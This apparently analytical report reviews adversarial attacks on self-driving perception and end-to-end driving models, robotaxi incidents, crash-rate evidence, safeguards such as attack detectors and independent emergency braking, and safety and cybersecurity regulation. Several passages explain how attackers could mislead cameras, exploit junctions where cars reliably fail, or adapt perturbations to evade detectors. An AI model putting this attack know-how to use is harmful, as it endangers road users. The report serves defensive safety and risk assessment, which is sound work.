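The closed inquiry into needless braking is more reassuring. Reports to Tesla and NHTSA covered about 25,900 cars, or nearly 4% of those under investigation, but NHTSA identified no collisions. Many drivers said the braking happened on fast roads in sunny weather, with shadows on the road. Tesla changed the software in early 2022, and reports to NHTSA fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025.

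If shadows were the cause, they acted as a natural perturbation that made cars slow down unnecessarily. An attacker could time a similar perturbation for when another vehicle was following closely.

In NHTSA's investigation of traffic violations, several Teslas using FSD ran a red light at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the error might be repeatable. Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. NHTSA's summary does not explain what misled the cars, but the junction seems to have triggered the error without anyone intending it. Someone who found such a place could predict where cars might fail without altering anything.

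Waymo's problem with school buses shows that a known fault can be hard to fix. The company finished updating its software on 17 November 2025 so that its cars would wait behind buses with flashing red lights, but most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after that date. The regulator is now checking whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents, so it is too early to attribute them to perception.

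### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h and seriously injuring her.

Cruise told NHTSA in its recall report that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. Pulling out of traffic can be a sensible minimal risk manoeuvre after a side collision, but it was dangerous with a person under the car. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash.

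No one manipulated the car, and the error came from a collision-detection subsystem, not an end-to-end model. The event is still useful evidence because the car had already braked and stopped when a misperception led its fallback action to cause further injury, with no driver to prevent it. An attack test that ended at the first impact would have missed the dragging.

The aftermath also shows how much investigators depend on the company for information. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging, even though the company had video of it. Three weeks after the crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and, separately, to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi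 business that December.

### When many robotaxis stop at once

Robotaxis in a fleet share software and remote support, so one fault can affect many cars, whereas a human driver's mistake usually affects one. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis stopped in Wuhan, China, and some passengers were stuck in the middle of traffic for up to 90 minutes. Traffic police confirmed that reports started at 8:57 pm. The cause was still unclear when the website Oddity Central described the event in *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026).

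Waymo's robotaxis have stalled in San Francisco several times. During a power cut in December 2025, they stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark. Waymo explained that its cars can treat such a junction as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker, and that too many requests had come in at once. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display. Popa's *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (2026) reports that some ran out of charge and blocked the road, and one caught fire after driving over a lit firework. No injuries were reported, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. In November, Waymo paused its Bay Area service during heavy rain, and The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* describes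 one car blocking a flooded junction.

Only the power cut closely resembles misled perception, because a change in the scene made many cars hesitate at the same time, although the cars had correctly recognised that the lights were off. The July stoppage had more to do with congestion and batteries. These events show that a fleet can block streets without a collision, and that remote help can run short when many cars need it.

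### How often driverless cars crash

The best evidence on driverless crash rates comes from Waymo's own researchers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury. Such crashes are rare, so this estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). The cars also had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions.

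The researchers published their method and counted crashes regardless of who was at fault, which makes the comparison more credible than a company's claim alone. But human drivers do not report every crash, so the human rates partly depend on estimates. The data also predate Waymo's public freeway service and much of its expansion. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes how Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they are not prepared for as the fleet grows.

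Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven on US roads, so one would expect only two or three deaths in 200 million miles of average human driving. A difference of one or two deaths over that distance could easily be due to chance.

On this evidence, a Waymo passenger is probably safer than someone in an average human-driven car, despite what researchers have found about adversarial perturbations. But the crash rate comes from driving in which attacks were rare or absent, so it doesn't show how safe the cars would be if attacks became common. Waymo's system also has lidar, radar and separate safety checks, so its crash rate doesn't apply to end-to-end driving in general.

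Comparable figures for other systems are harder to find. Tesla's driver-assistance systems were involved in a record 236 reported crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). Avride's fleet of about 200 cars had 16 crashes (NHTSA). Without the number of miles driven on similar roads, neither count can show whether the cars crash more or less often than human drivers.

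## Which safeguards limit the harm, and what do they cost?

Automatic emergency braking with its own sensor has the best test results of any safeguard. In simulations of openpilot, it prevented every crash that a false distance reading would otherwise have caused, while braking that relied on the false data prevented fewer than one in five. Other safeguards act earlier, by making the model harder to mislead, detecting altered images or rejecting a dangerous path. The last safeguard is the driver or a minimal risk manoeuvre. All of these have drawbacks, such as extra hardware, worse driving in normal conditions or needless stops, and researchers have tested most of them only in simulation.

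### Training on altered images

Adversarial training adds deliberately altered images to the training data so that the model learns to drive properly despite them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) say in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* that they were the first to apply it to end-to-end driving models. They further trained finished versions of UniAD and VAD while disturbing both the images and the signals that pass between parts of the network. The table shows the average path error on recorded data.

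| Images | UniAD before | UniAD after | VAD before | VAD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.08 m | 1.28 m | 0.73 m | 1.08 m |
| Strongest of six standard attacks | 2.55 m | 1.78 m | 1.35 m | 1.24 m |

UniAD's error fell by 30% under attack but rose by 19% on clean images. The trade-off was much worse for VAD, whose error fell by 8% under attack and rose by 48% on clean images. Most cars will rarely or never be attacked, so a loss of accuracy in ordinary driving could easily outweigh the benefit.

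The closed-loop results are less clear. In CARLA, an attack cut VAD's driving score from 37.7 to 25.6. The retrained model's score under the same attack is 35.4 in the results table but 26.9 in the text, so retraining restored either most of the loss or almost none of it. UniAD lost only 1.5 points to the attack, which left little to restore. Zhang and colleagues give no driving score for the retrained models without an attack, so the effect of retraining on normal closed-loop driving is unknown. For UniAD, each pass through the training data took a day on eight data-centre processors, and three passes brought most of the benefit.

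Later results are consistent with this but come from other settings. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), retraining the image-processing part of a robot model lowered its failure rate by 19% to 36% under four kinds of altered image in simulated handling tasks. In *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), the proposed driving model kept a collision-free path in blurred scenes where another model's planned path led to a collision. However, the selection rule admitted only scenes where the other model failed, and none of the image faults was an attack.

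Developers can also filter each image before the model receives it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on openpilot's model in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*. For vehicles less than 20 metres ahead, one attack shifted the estimated distance by 18 metres on average. A filter that makes random changes to the image reduced this error to under 5 metres. But when the images contained only harmless random noise, the same filter increased the error at distances of 60 to 80 metres from almost zero to 24 metres.

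### Comparing sensors and successive images

A car can check its sensors against one another, for example with a vote like Mobileye's between camera, radar and lidar. Suppose each sensor is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent. A two-out-of-three vote is then wrong about 0.03% of the time. If an attacker makes the camera wrong every time, the vote fails whenever the radar or the lidar is also wrong, or about 2% of the time, which is far better than relying on the misled camera but worse than the 1% error rate of either other sensor alone.

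A system with several sensors does not necessarily compare them. TransFuser and InterFuser both crashed when their cameras were disturbed, even though the lidar still worked, because a network that merges the data may still rely heavily on the images. Comparison also requires outputs that describe the same thing. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a method that checks for contradictions between two perception tasks, such as an object that one model outlines and another does not find. An end-to-end system without such side tasks would need extra models to run this check.

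Comparing successive images can reveal a false object that appears suddenly, because most of the scene should barely change from one image to the next. This needs no extra hardware, but a real object can appear just as suddenly, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van. If a system processes 20 images a second and waits for four more before acting on the first, it reacts 0.2 seconds later. At 50 km/h, the car travels almost three metres in that time.

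### A perfect detector that might raise 120 false alarms an hour

Sahu and colleagues built an attack detector that uses both kinds of comparison. It takes images from three overlapping cameras at two successive moments and labels the newer set as clean or as showing one of the three disturbances they used against TransFuser and InterFuser. They trained it on one simulated route and tested it on another, where it labelled all 4,450 samples correctly. It needs no access to the driving model, and each check takes 0.16 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card.

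Of those samples, 1,780 were clean, and the detector raised no false alarm on any of them. This does not prove that its false alarm rate is zero. If the rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no false alarm in $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible with 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

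If a detector raises no false alarms on 1,780 samples, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate at about 0.17%. At that rate, a car that checks 20 images a second, or 72,000 an hour, would raise about 120 false alarms an hour. The same rule limits what crash records can prove about attacks.

The true number may be far lower, and the calculation treats every image as independent. Because the test samples were a second apart, the limit would be closer to six alarms an hour if each false alarm lasted about a second. However, all the samples came from one short simulated route, so many must have looked alike, and real rain or an unfamiliar town could cause false alarms that this route did not. To show that false alarms occur less than once in 1,000 hours, a developer would need about 3,000 hours of varied driving without one.

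Small error rates matter because a car processes so many images. The best of the older detectors in the same test was 98.1% accurate, but it wrongly flagged 2.5% of the clean images, which would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour.

Real attacks are also presumably very rare. Suppose a much better detector raises one false alarm every 100 hours, and a car encounters an attack once every 100,000 hours. Even if the detector never misses an attack, it will raise 1,000 false alarms for each real attack.

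The perfect result also applies only to disturbances the detector was trained on. A detector trained only on clean images could in principle catch unfamiliar attacks too. Sahu and colleagues tested two such detectors. Both flagged every blurred image, but they also flagged more than 99% of the clean ones.

### Why attackers who adapt are harder to detect

In most tests, the attacks do not take the detector into account. An adaptive attacker knows that a detector exists and looks for a disturbance that both misleads the driving system and passes as normal. The relevant measure is then the detector's performance on the worst disturbance this attacker can find, which may be much lower than its average on a fixed set of examples. A detector that catches 99.9% of known examples could still miss a new one every time it appears. The attacker also has the advantage of acting second, because the developer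 has to release a detector before anyone can study it.

Sahu and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner, who got past ten published detection methods in 2017, and acknowledge that their own tests assume an attacker who does not know about the detector. They also argue that adapting an attack to evade the detector would require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which background noise makes difficult. This is plausible for sound and electromagnetic attacks but does not apply to changes in the digital image.

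Robust training is also less effective against attacks designed to defeat it. When Zhang and colleagues designed attacks specifically for their retrained UniAD, the worst raised its path error to 2.48 metres, compared with 1.78 metres for the strongest standard attack. The training still helped, since the same attack caused an error of 5.97 metres in the original model. These attacks relied on access to signals inside the network, which few real attackers would have.

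### Checking the planned path

A check on the planned path only needs to detect a dangerous plan, not the attack behind it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains the usual design, called Simplex, which pairs a capable but unproven controller with a simple, verified one that takes over when a safety condition is at risk. Some checks are very limited. *Mosaic* (2026) describes two planners that brake if they predict an at-fault collision within two seconds, but only at speeds below 18 km/h.

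Checks can also cover speed limits and other traffic rules. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes rule checkers with a mathematical proof that no programming error will make them miss a violation. The proof doesn't cover the input data, so if a pedestrian is missing from the scene the checker receives, it will approve a path through the pedestrian's position.

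*Argus* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) added a path check to three end-to-end driving models, TCP, UniAD and VAD, in the CARLA simulator. Argus predicts where the car and other road users will be over the next three seconds. If several recent checks predict a collision or a missed stop signal, or if the car has stalled without a valid reason, a rule-based driver takes over until the model's plans look safe again. On the Bench2Drive routes, UniAD's driving score rose from 44.6 to 68.6 and VAD's from 43.3 to 67.0, and collisions per kilometre fell by about half. Overall, Argus prevented 64% of violations.

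These were the models' ordinary mistakes, not the results of an attack. Argus sees the scene through the car's cameras, so an attack on the cameras could mislead both the model and the check. Its safety guarantee also assumes accurate perception. The rule-based driver's settings include a braking deceleration of 20 m/s², more than twice what an ordinary car can achieve on a dry road.

The published accuracy figure is a poor measure of how many takeovers are unnecessary. Wang and colleagues report a score of 0.899 on a measure that gives much more weight to catching violations than to avoiding false alarms. A check that caught every violation could reach this score even if 53% of its takeovers were unnecessary.

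### Learned collision warnings

*CATPlan* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to read the internal features of UniAD or VAD and estimate whether the planned path will lead to a collision. When the network was set to catch 50% of collisions on real recorded drives, 45.6% of its alarms were correct with VAD and 31.3% with UniAD. With a simpler method, which compares the planned path with the predicted paths of other road users, only about 7% were correct with either model.

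About 6% of VAD's plans in this test counted as collisions, a category that included passing too close to another road user. At that rate, CATPlan would catch 31 of the 62 collisions in 1,000 plans and raise 37 false alarms. If collisions were rarer, at one in 10,000 plans, and CATPlan otherwise performed the same, it would raise nearly 800 false alarms for every collision it caught.

CATPlan has a more serious weakness against attacks. In one example, UniAD failed to detect a bus in front of the car, and CATPlan missed the collision because the features it reads contained nothing about the bus. An attack that hides an object could cause the same failure, but Xiong and colleagues tested only ordinary errors.

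A later system uses the warning to change how the car drives. In *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), feeding a collision-risk estimate into the driving model raised its closed-loop driving score by 14%. A noisier estimate made the car drive worse than it did with no estimate.

When a model writes out its reasoning, another possible check is whether its path matches the manoeuvre it stated. *Drive the Thoughts* examined 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5 by hand. In 50 of them the reasoning was unreliable, usually because it described something that the images did not support. Of the other 100, 26 had a path that did not match the reasoning, and seven of those paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. Even a perfect comparison would have flagged 19 safe paths along with the seven unsafe ones, and missed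 two unsafe ones. The automatic versions of the check also made mistakes.

### Emergency braking and the driver in the openpilot study

Automatic emergency braking measures the distance and closing speed to whatever is ahead and brakes when a collision appears imminent, regardless of the planned path. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested how well it protects a car running openpilot, and whether it matters if the brake relies on the same misled sensor as openpilot.

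The experiments ran openpilot in a simulator, in six situations in which a car travelling at 80 km/h approaches slower traffic. They changed the model's output directly, rather than the images, by amounts that earlier attack studies had reported. These changes made the vehicle ahead seem farther away, steered the car off course, or did both. Each type of error had 120 runs, and without safeguards every run ended in a crash or a lane departure. The table shows the share of these accidents that each combination of safeguards prevented.

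| Safeguards | False distance | False steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake using the misled data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency brake using independent data | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver alone | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and limits on openpilot's commands | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, limits and brake using the misled data | 51% | 47% | 50% |
| Driver, limits and brake using independent data | 100% | 53% | 52% |

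The false distance made the time to collision look longer than it was, so a brake that used this distance usually acted too late or not at all. The distance was correct in the steering tests, so the two kinds of brake performed almost equally there. They prevented some lane departures only because the car stopped before it left the lane.

The 100% result comes from favourable conditions. By the rule of three, 120 runs without a crash are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 2.5%, and the runs covered only 12 different set-ups, each repeated ten times. The independent data were also free of errors, unlike data from a real radar. At 80 km/h, the brake applied 90% of full braking once the time to collision fell below about 5.9 seconds, almost three times the threshold in the simple rule that Ljungbergh and colleagues tested. A brake this cautious might often activate unnecessarily in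 normal traffic, but Chen and colleagues give no figures for this.

The simulated driver took 2.5 seconds to react, during which a car at 80 km/h travels 56 metres. The published outcomes for the driver alone in the false-distance tests add up to only 92%, so the 40% figure for those tests is uncertain. Faster reactions helped most with steering errors, where a driver who reacted in one second prevented 78% of accidents and one who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40%. In the false-distance tests, even the fastest driver prevented 53% of crashes. Real drivers may do worse, because the simulated one never looked away.

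Safeguards can also interfere with one another. When both errors occurred together, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, the driver with the command limits prevented 38%, and the driver with both the limits and emergency braking prevented about 50%. The limits, which cap openpilot's braking at 3.5 m/s², or their interaction with the driver seem the more likely cause of the drop. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the emergency brake, which overrides the driver, but this fits their figures less well because adding the brake to the other two safeguards raised the rate.

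A learned backup controller did worse. It nearly eliminated collisions with the vehicle ahead in the false-distance tests, but lane departures rose from 18% to 66% of runs, even though the controller received correct data. Slippery roads also weakened the safeguards. When grip was a quarter of normal, the driver, the command limits and a brake that relied on the misled perception together prevented only 18% of accidents caused by false steering.

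### Bringing the car to safety without a driver

A driverless car has to carry out its own minimal risk manoeuvre, possibly using sensors it has just flagged as unreliable. Slowing gently at 2 m/s², it needs 48 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but 233 metres and 15 seconds from 110 km/h. During that time it has to stay in its lane or reach the hard shoulder. Braking harder shortens the distance but endangers the vehicles behind.

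The car therefore needs to prepare its fallback before anything goes wrong. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) tested this idea on a simulated aircraft landing. The controller made sure it could always abort the landing safely. A car could do the same by keeping a route to the hard shoulder open, but it would sometimes have to drive more slowly or avoid the middle lanes.

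The fallback may also have weaker guarantees than normal driving. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), the system brakes when none of its candidate paths passes the safety check, but the braking does not have to pass that check. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) sets out a series of fallbacks for robots that starts with a safe stop, followed by backing up to an earlier safe position, and ends with a request for human control. Backing up may work in a warehouse but rarely on a motorway.

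### When is stopping the more dangerous choice?

Suppose an alarm has a probability $p$ of being correct. Let $L_{\text{drive}}$ be the expected harm if the car drives on while misled, and $L_{\text{stop}}$ the expected harm of stopping where it is. Stopping is safer only if

$$p \times L_{\text{drive}} > L_{\text{stop}}$$

On a quiet side street, stopping might do a thousandth of the harm of driving on while misled, so even an alarm with a 0.2% chance of being correct would justify it. In a live motorway lane, stopping might do a tenth of the harm of driving on, so the car should stop only if the alarm is more than 10% likely to be correct. An alarm from the detector with 1,000 false alarms for each real attack would not justify stopping in either place. These ratios are illustrative, but they show why one fixed response to every alarm is a poor design. Stopping is also a bad choice on a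 level crossing, just past a blind bend or in front of a fire station.

Instead of making a full stop, the car can often slow down and leave a larger gap. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter and usually endangers following traffic less than stopping. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends this kind of controlled reduction when a system can't maintain its normal operating conditions.

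In a supervised car, the system can pass the alarm to the driver, whose own view of the road provides an independent check when only the cameras are misled. A false alarm then takes only a moment of the driver's attention, though drivers may start to ignore a system that warns them too often. This safeguard works only if the driver is watching the road and has time to act, and the openpilot results suggest that a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react is often too late.

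A driverless car doesn't depend on a driver staying attentive, but it can tolerate far fewer false alarms because each one has to change how it drives. It also needs another source of information to replace the driver's eyes. Radar and lidar can provide this for some errors, but they require extra hardware. A driverless car with only cameras has no driver or other type of sensor to check them against.

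If a fleet stopped at every alarm, attackers could also block streets just by setting off the detector. Caution can cause needless stops even without an attacker, and Sahu and colleagues attribute InterFuser's to its safety controller. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* therefore recommends that developers report how often a system falls back as well as how often it collides.

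## How is the risk assessed for a driving system in use?

To assess the risk that someone deliberately misleads a driving system, developers have to combine two kinds of analysis. Safety analysis rates failures that happen by chance, while security analysis rates how hard it would be for someone to cause a failure on purpose. Regulators mostly let manufacturers choose the tests. As of late 2026, none of the main rules appears to require a specific test against manipulated perception.

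### How safety analysis rates a failure

ISO 26262, the main international standard on electronic faults in road vehicles, rates each hazard in a particular driving situation on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure describes how often the car is in that situation, from E0 (practically never) to E4 (on almost every drive, or during more than 10% of driving time). Controllability runs from C0 to C3. At C2, at least 90% of drivers or other people involved could avoid the harm, and at C3, fewer than 90% could.

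Together, the three ratings determine an integrity level, which sets how rigorously the developer has to design and test the function. If none of the ratings is zero, the level depends on their sum. A sum of 10 means level D, the strictest, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken chip or a programming error. But an end-to-end model may miss a pedestrian in low sun even though every part works as designed, and ISO 21448 covers this kind of failure. It requires developers to look for conditions that expose a weakness in the design, such as glare, and for dangerous situations they don't yet know about. An attacker might exploit the same weaknesses, but ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to security analysis.

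### Why a deliberate act has no ordinary accident rate

The exposure rating assumes that a failure and a dangerous situation coincide by chance. Suppose a random fault stops a car from responding to pedestrians for a few seconds, and someone is crossing ahead during 1% of driving time. Of 1,000 such faults, about 10 will endanger a pedestrian. Someone who causes the same failure on purpose can wait until a pedestrian is crossing, so 1,000 deliberate failures could all be dangerous, about 100 times as many as with random faults.

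An attack may go from unknown to frequent once a working method circulates, whereas random hardware faults do not become more common when information about them is published. Attacks on different cars are also not independent, because a method that works on one car may work on every car with the same software.

Insurers can estimate how often burglaries happen, even though burglary is deliberate, because many burglars act independently and there are years of claims to count. No comparable record exists for attempts to mislead self-driving cars. An analyst can still assume one attempt a year in a given city and calculate what would happen, but a safety analysis shouldn't present the result as if the rate had been measured.

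Under the security standard ISO/SAE 21434, analysts rate an attack's feasibility instead of its frequency. The rating depends on how much time, expertise, knowledge of the system, opportunity and equipment an attacker would need, and runs from very low to high. Analysts separately rate the impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy, from negligible to severe. They combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5, and the manufacturer decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

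The feasibility rating measures how difficult an attack is and doesn't account for motive. For example, it was easy to stop a robotaxi with a traffic cone long before protesters in San Francisco wanted to do so. The rating can therefore overstate the risk from an easy attack that nobody wants to carry out, but it has the advantage of not depending on guesses about people's future motives.

### One hazard rated both ways

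Suppose a car on a city street approaches a pedestrian at 50 km/h and the system does not brake. The table shows ratings for this hazard with and without a supervising driver. The ratings are illustrative, and a real analysis would need data about the particular car and the roads it drives on.

| Rating | With a supervising driver | Without a driver |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S3 | S3 |
| Exposure | E4 | E4 |
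| Controllability | C3, or C2 with strong evidence | C3 |
| Integrity level | D, or C with strong evidence | D |
| Security impact | Severe | Severe |
| Attack feasibility | Low, provisionally | Low, provisionally |
| Security risk value | 3 out of 5 | 3 out of 5 |

The severity rating is close to the boundary for S3. ISO 26262 guidance suggests S3 if the chance of the most serious injuries exceeds 10%, and Monfort and Mueller's injury curve puts the risk of death at about 10% at this speed. A tall vehicle increases the risk, so a cautious analyst would choose S3. Exposure is E4 because a car in a city brakes for pedestrians on almost every drive. For a car that rarely leaves the motorway, E3 or lower might be appropriate.

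Controllability is C3 without a driver, since nobody in the car can brake and the pedestrian may not be able to jump clear. If the pedestrian is 25 metres away, a supervising driver has only 1.8 seconds to notice that the car isn't braking and to react. To justify C2, the developer would have to show that at least 90% of drivers would prevent the harm. The simulated driver in the openpilot study, who never looked away, prevented between 40% and 69% of accidents.

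The scale gives a C3 rating both to a car whose driver prevents two-thirds of crashes and to a car with nobody in the driver's seat, even though the supervised car is safer. Analysts should therefore record the driver's expected effect separately.

The security impact is severe because its safety part follows the severity class. A low attack feasibility rating is a reasonable starting point for a production car whose maker keeps the model secret. An attacker would need specialist skills and knowledge of the system, and almost all attempts failed on the commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested. But those tests covered only four cars and involved signs, not pedestrians. A medium rating would be more cautious for a system with a public model, and evidence that a method works on real cars should also raise the rating. In the example matrix in ISO/SAE 21434, a severe impact gives a risk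 value of 4 with medium feasibility and 5 with high feasibility.

Developers have to combine the analyses of faults and attacks when they choose safeguards. ISO 26262 allows them to divide a strict requirement between two independent parts. Two cameras with separate wiring and power may be independent with respect to random faults, but an altered object in the scene can mislead both. Developers therefore have to show that the parts are independent for both faults and attacks. An emergency brake with its own radar is more likely to meet both conditions than a second camera.

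Level D also has a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. Meeting this target does not show that the model will recognise a pedestrian, because a misled model can fail even when all the hardware works. The developer needs a separate limit for failures that occur without a fault, and neither the target nor this limit covers attacks.

### What a safety case has to show

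A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires the developer to state safety claims, support them with arguments and evidence, consider a long list of possible problems and obtain an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for driving. Once the system is in use, the developer must also track measurements that would show if a claim was wrong.

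ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It requires developers to derive safety requirements for the trained model, show that the training and test data are suitable, and analyse how the model's errors could cause harm. They must also justify the remaining risk and keep monitoring the model after release.

According to Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, both standards link model errors to failures of the whole system and stress the importance of understanding which inputs matter for safety. They also cite research that found no established link between safety requirements for a whole vehicle and performance guarantees for its components, especially in perception. Another researcher they cite concludes that no single form of evidence is enough to ensure safety.

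End-to-end models make this link especially hard to establish. In the braking example, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 21 metres to stop, so the developer of a modular system can require the perception component to report a pedestrian from well beyond that distance, and test this on thousands of recordings. If an end-to-end model has no output that reports pedestrians, the developer can test only whether the car brakes.

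When a self-driving car stops in front of a pedestrian, the stop alone doesn't show why the model braked. It may have responded to the pedestrian, or to a crossing or a queue of cars that often appears in the same images. If it relied on the crossing, it may fail to brake when someone steps onto the road elsewhere. Developers can look for the cause by varying one feature of the scene at a time, but they can't test every combination.

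Evidence about attacks is even harder to supply. A developer can estimate how often ordinary glare causes a failure by sampling drives in low sun. The risk from an attack depends on the worst input that somebody could find, and failing to find a successful attack does not show that none exists. A safety case should therefore state who searched, what they knew about the system and how much effort they made, because an unsuccessful search means little without this information.

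A developer can base part of the safety argument on a simpler component, such as an independent emergency brake, whose requirements engineers can state and test. The developer then has to prove less about the model, but still needs other evidence for hazards that the brake can't detect, such as a red light at an empty crossing.

### What UN Regulation 155 requires

The most relevant rule in force is UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), on vehicle cybersecurity. UNECE is the United Nations commission that manages many international vehicle rules. A manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for how it manages security. It must then assess the risks for each vehicle type, protect the vehicle against them and test that protection. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures, focusing on risks the assessment rated high.

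The list of threats that manufacturers have to consider includes interference with sensors and manipulation of the information a sensor collects. The regulation's example of manipulation is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor, which is very different from misleading a camera. For these threats, it lists controls on remote access and measures against unauthorised access, but neither would help if someone altered an object at the roadside. For other kinds of data manipulation, the regulation suggests comparing information from different sources, which could also help against altered objects.

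Whether an altered roadside object falls under the regulation is debatable. UNECE defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and altering the object does not change the car's electronics. But manufacturers also have to consider any other relevant risk and, if a listed countermeasure is insufficient, find another. The better reading is therefore that they should assess manipulated perception. However, the regulation names no test for it, and an official test is less likely if the manufacturer rates the risk as low.

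This could change without an amendment. Approval authorities have to share the methods and criteria they use, and if they disagree, the responsible UN working party has to settle on a common interpretation. The authorities could use this process to agree on what counts as sufficient testing of misled perception.

### The new UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, UNECE adopted a Global Technical Regulation on automated driving systems (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). It takes effect only where countries bring it into their own law. A parallel rule, UN Regulation 185, would allow countries to recognise one another's approvals but is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. Regulation 185 will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

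According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a summary by a website that tracks vehicle rules, manufacturers' main duties are to have a safety management system and a safety case, to test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and to monitor and report on vehicles in service. The summary mentions no separate test of manipulated perception. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the draft relied on this kind of safety assurance rather than on explicit performance metrics.

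This approach has advantages for end-to-end systems, because a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date and developers could train their models to pass it. The new rules also require test environments, including simulators, to be credible, according to UN News (2026). A developer who relies on simulated attacks would have to show that the simulator reproduces the relevant features of real attacks. The disadvantage of this approach is that two manufacturers could both comply after doing very different amounts of testing against attacks.

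AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle security products, describes the new framework in its post *The UN GTR for ADS* as consistent with Regulation 155 and with Regulation 156, which covers software updates. If the driving rules rely on Regulation 155 for security, they will be as unclear as it is about altered objects in the scene.

Official guidance, still in draft, might remove some of this uncertainty. UNECE's vehicle forum could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). One proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit. An object that misleads a camera leaves the control unit intact, so a manufacturer might decide it need not report this as a security issue.

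In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the international motoring federation FIA calls the rules the start of an evolving framework rather than "the definitive validation of this technology". The rules cover only systems that do all the driving. Supervised products fall under a different UN regulation, No. 171, in countries that apply it.

### National and EU requirements

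The United States does not belong to the treaty behind Regulations 155 and 185. Its manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety standard requires a test against manipulated perception. The country is, however, a member of the treaty behind the Global Technical Regulation. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that member countries are expected to start bringing such a regulation into national law, but can decline if they give written reasons.

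Federal policy is moving towards fewer rules. In June 2026, NHTSA published 14 final rules to remove obsolete regulatory text, according to *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington. These removals neither weaken nor strengthen protection against attacks. NHTSA's main power over a car that is easy to mislead is still to seek a recall after the car is on sale.

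The EU applies Regulation 155 to new vehicles and has a separate approval procedure for fully automated ones. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, that procedure covers transport within a predefined area, transport between fixed points and automated parking. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the procedure in March but does not appear to include a dedicated test of manipulated perception. The EU's AI Act mentions inputs designed to make a model err, but it largely leaves road vehicles to the vehicle rules. The Commission is supposed to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes those rules, so the EU has a clear legal route to introducing such a test.

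Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act itself does not require testing against manipulated perception and leaves technical details to later rules. Gardner expects the UN regulation to help prepare Britain for automated vehicles.

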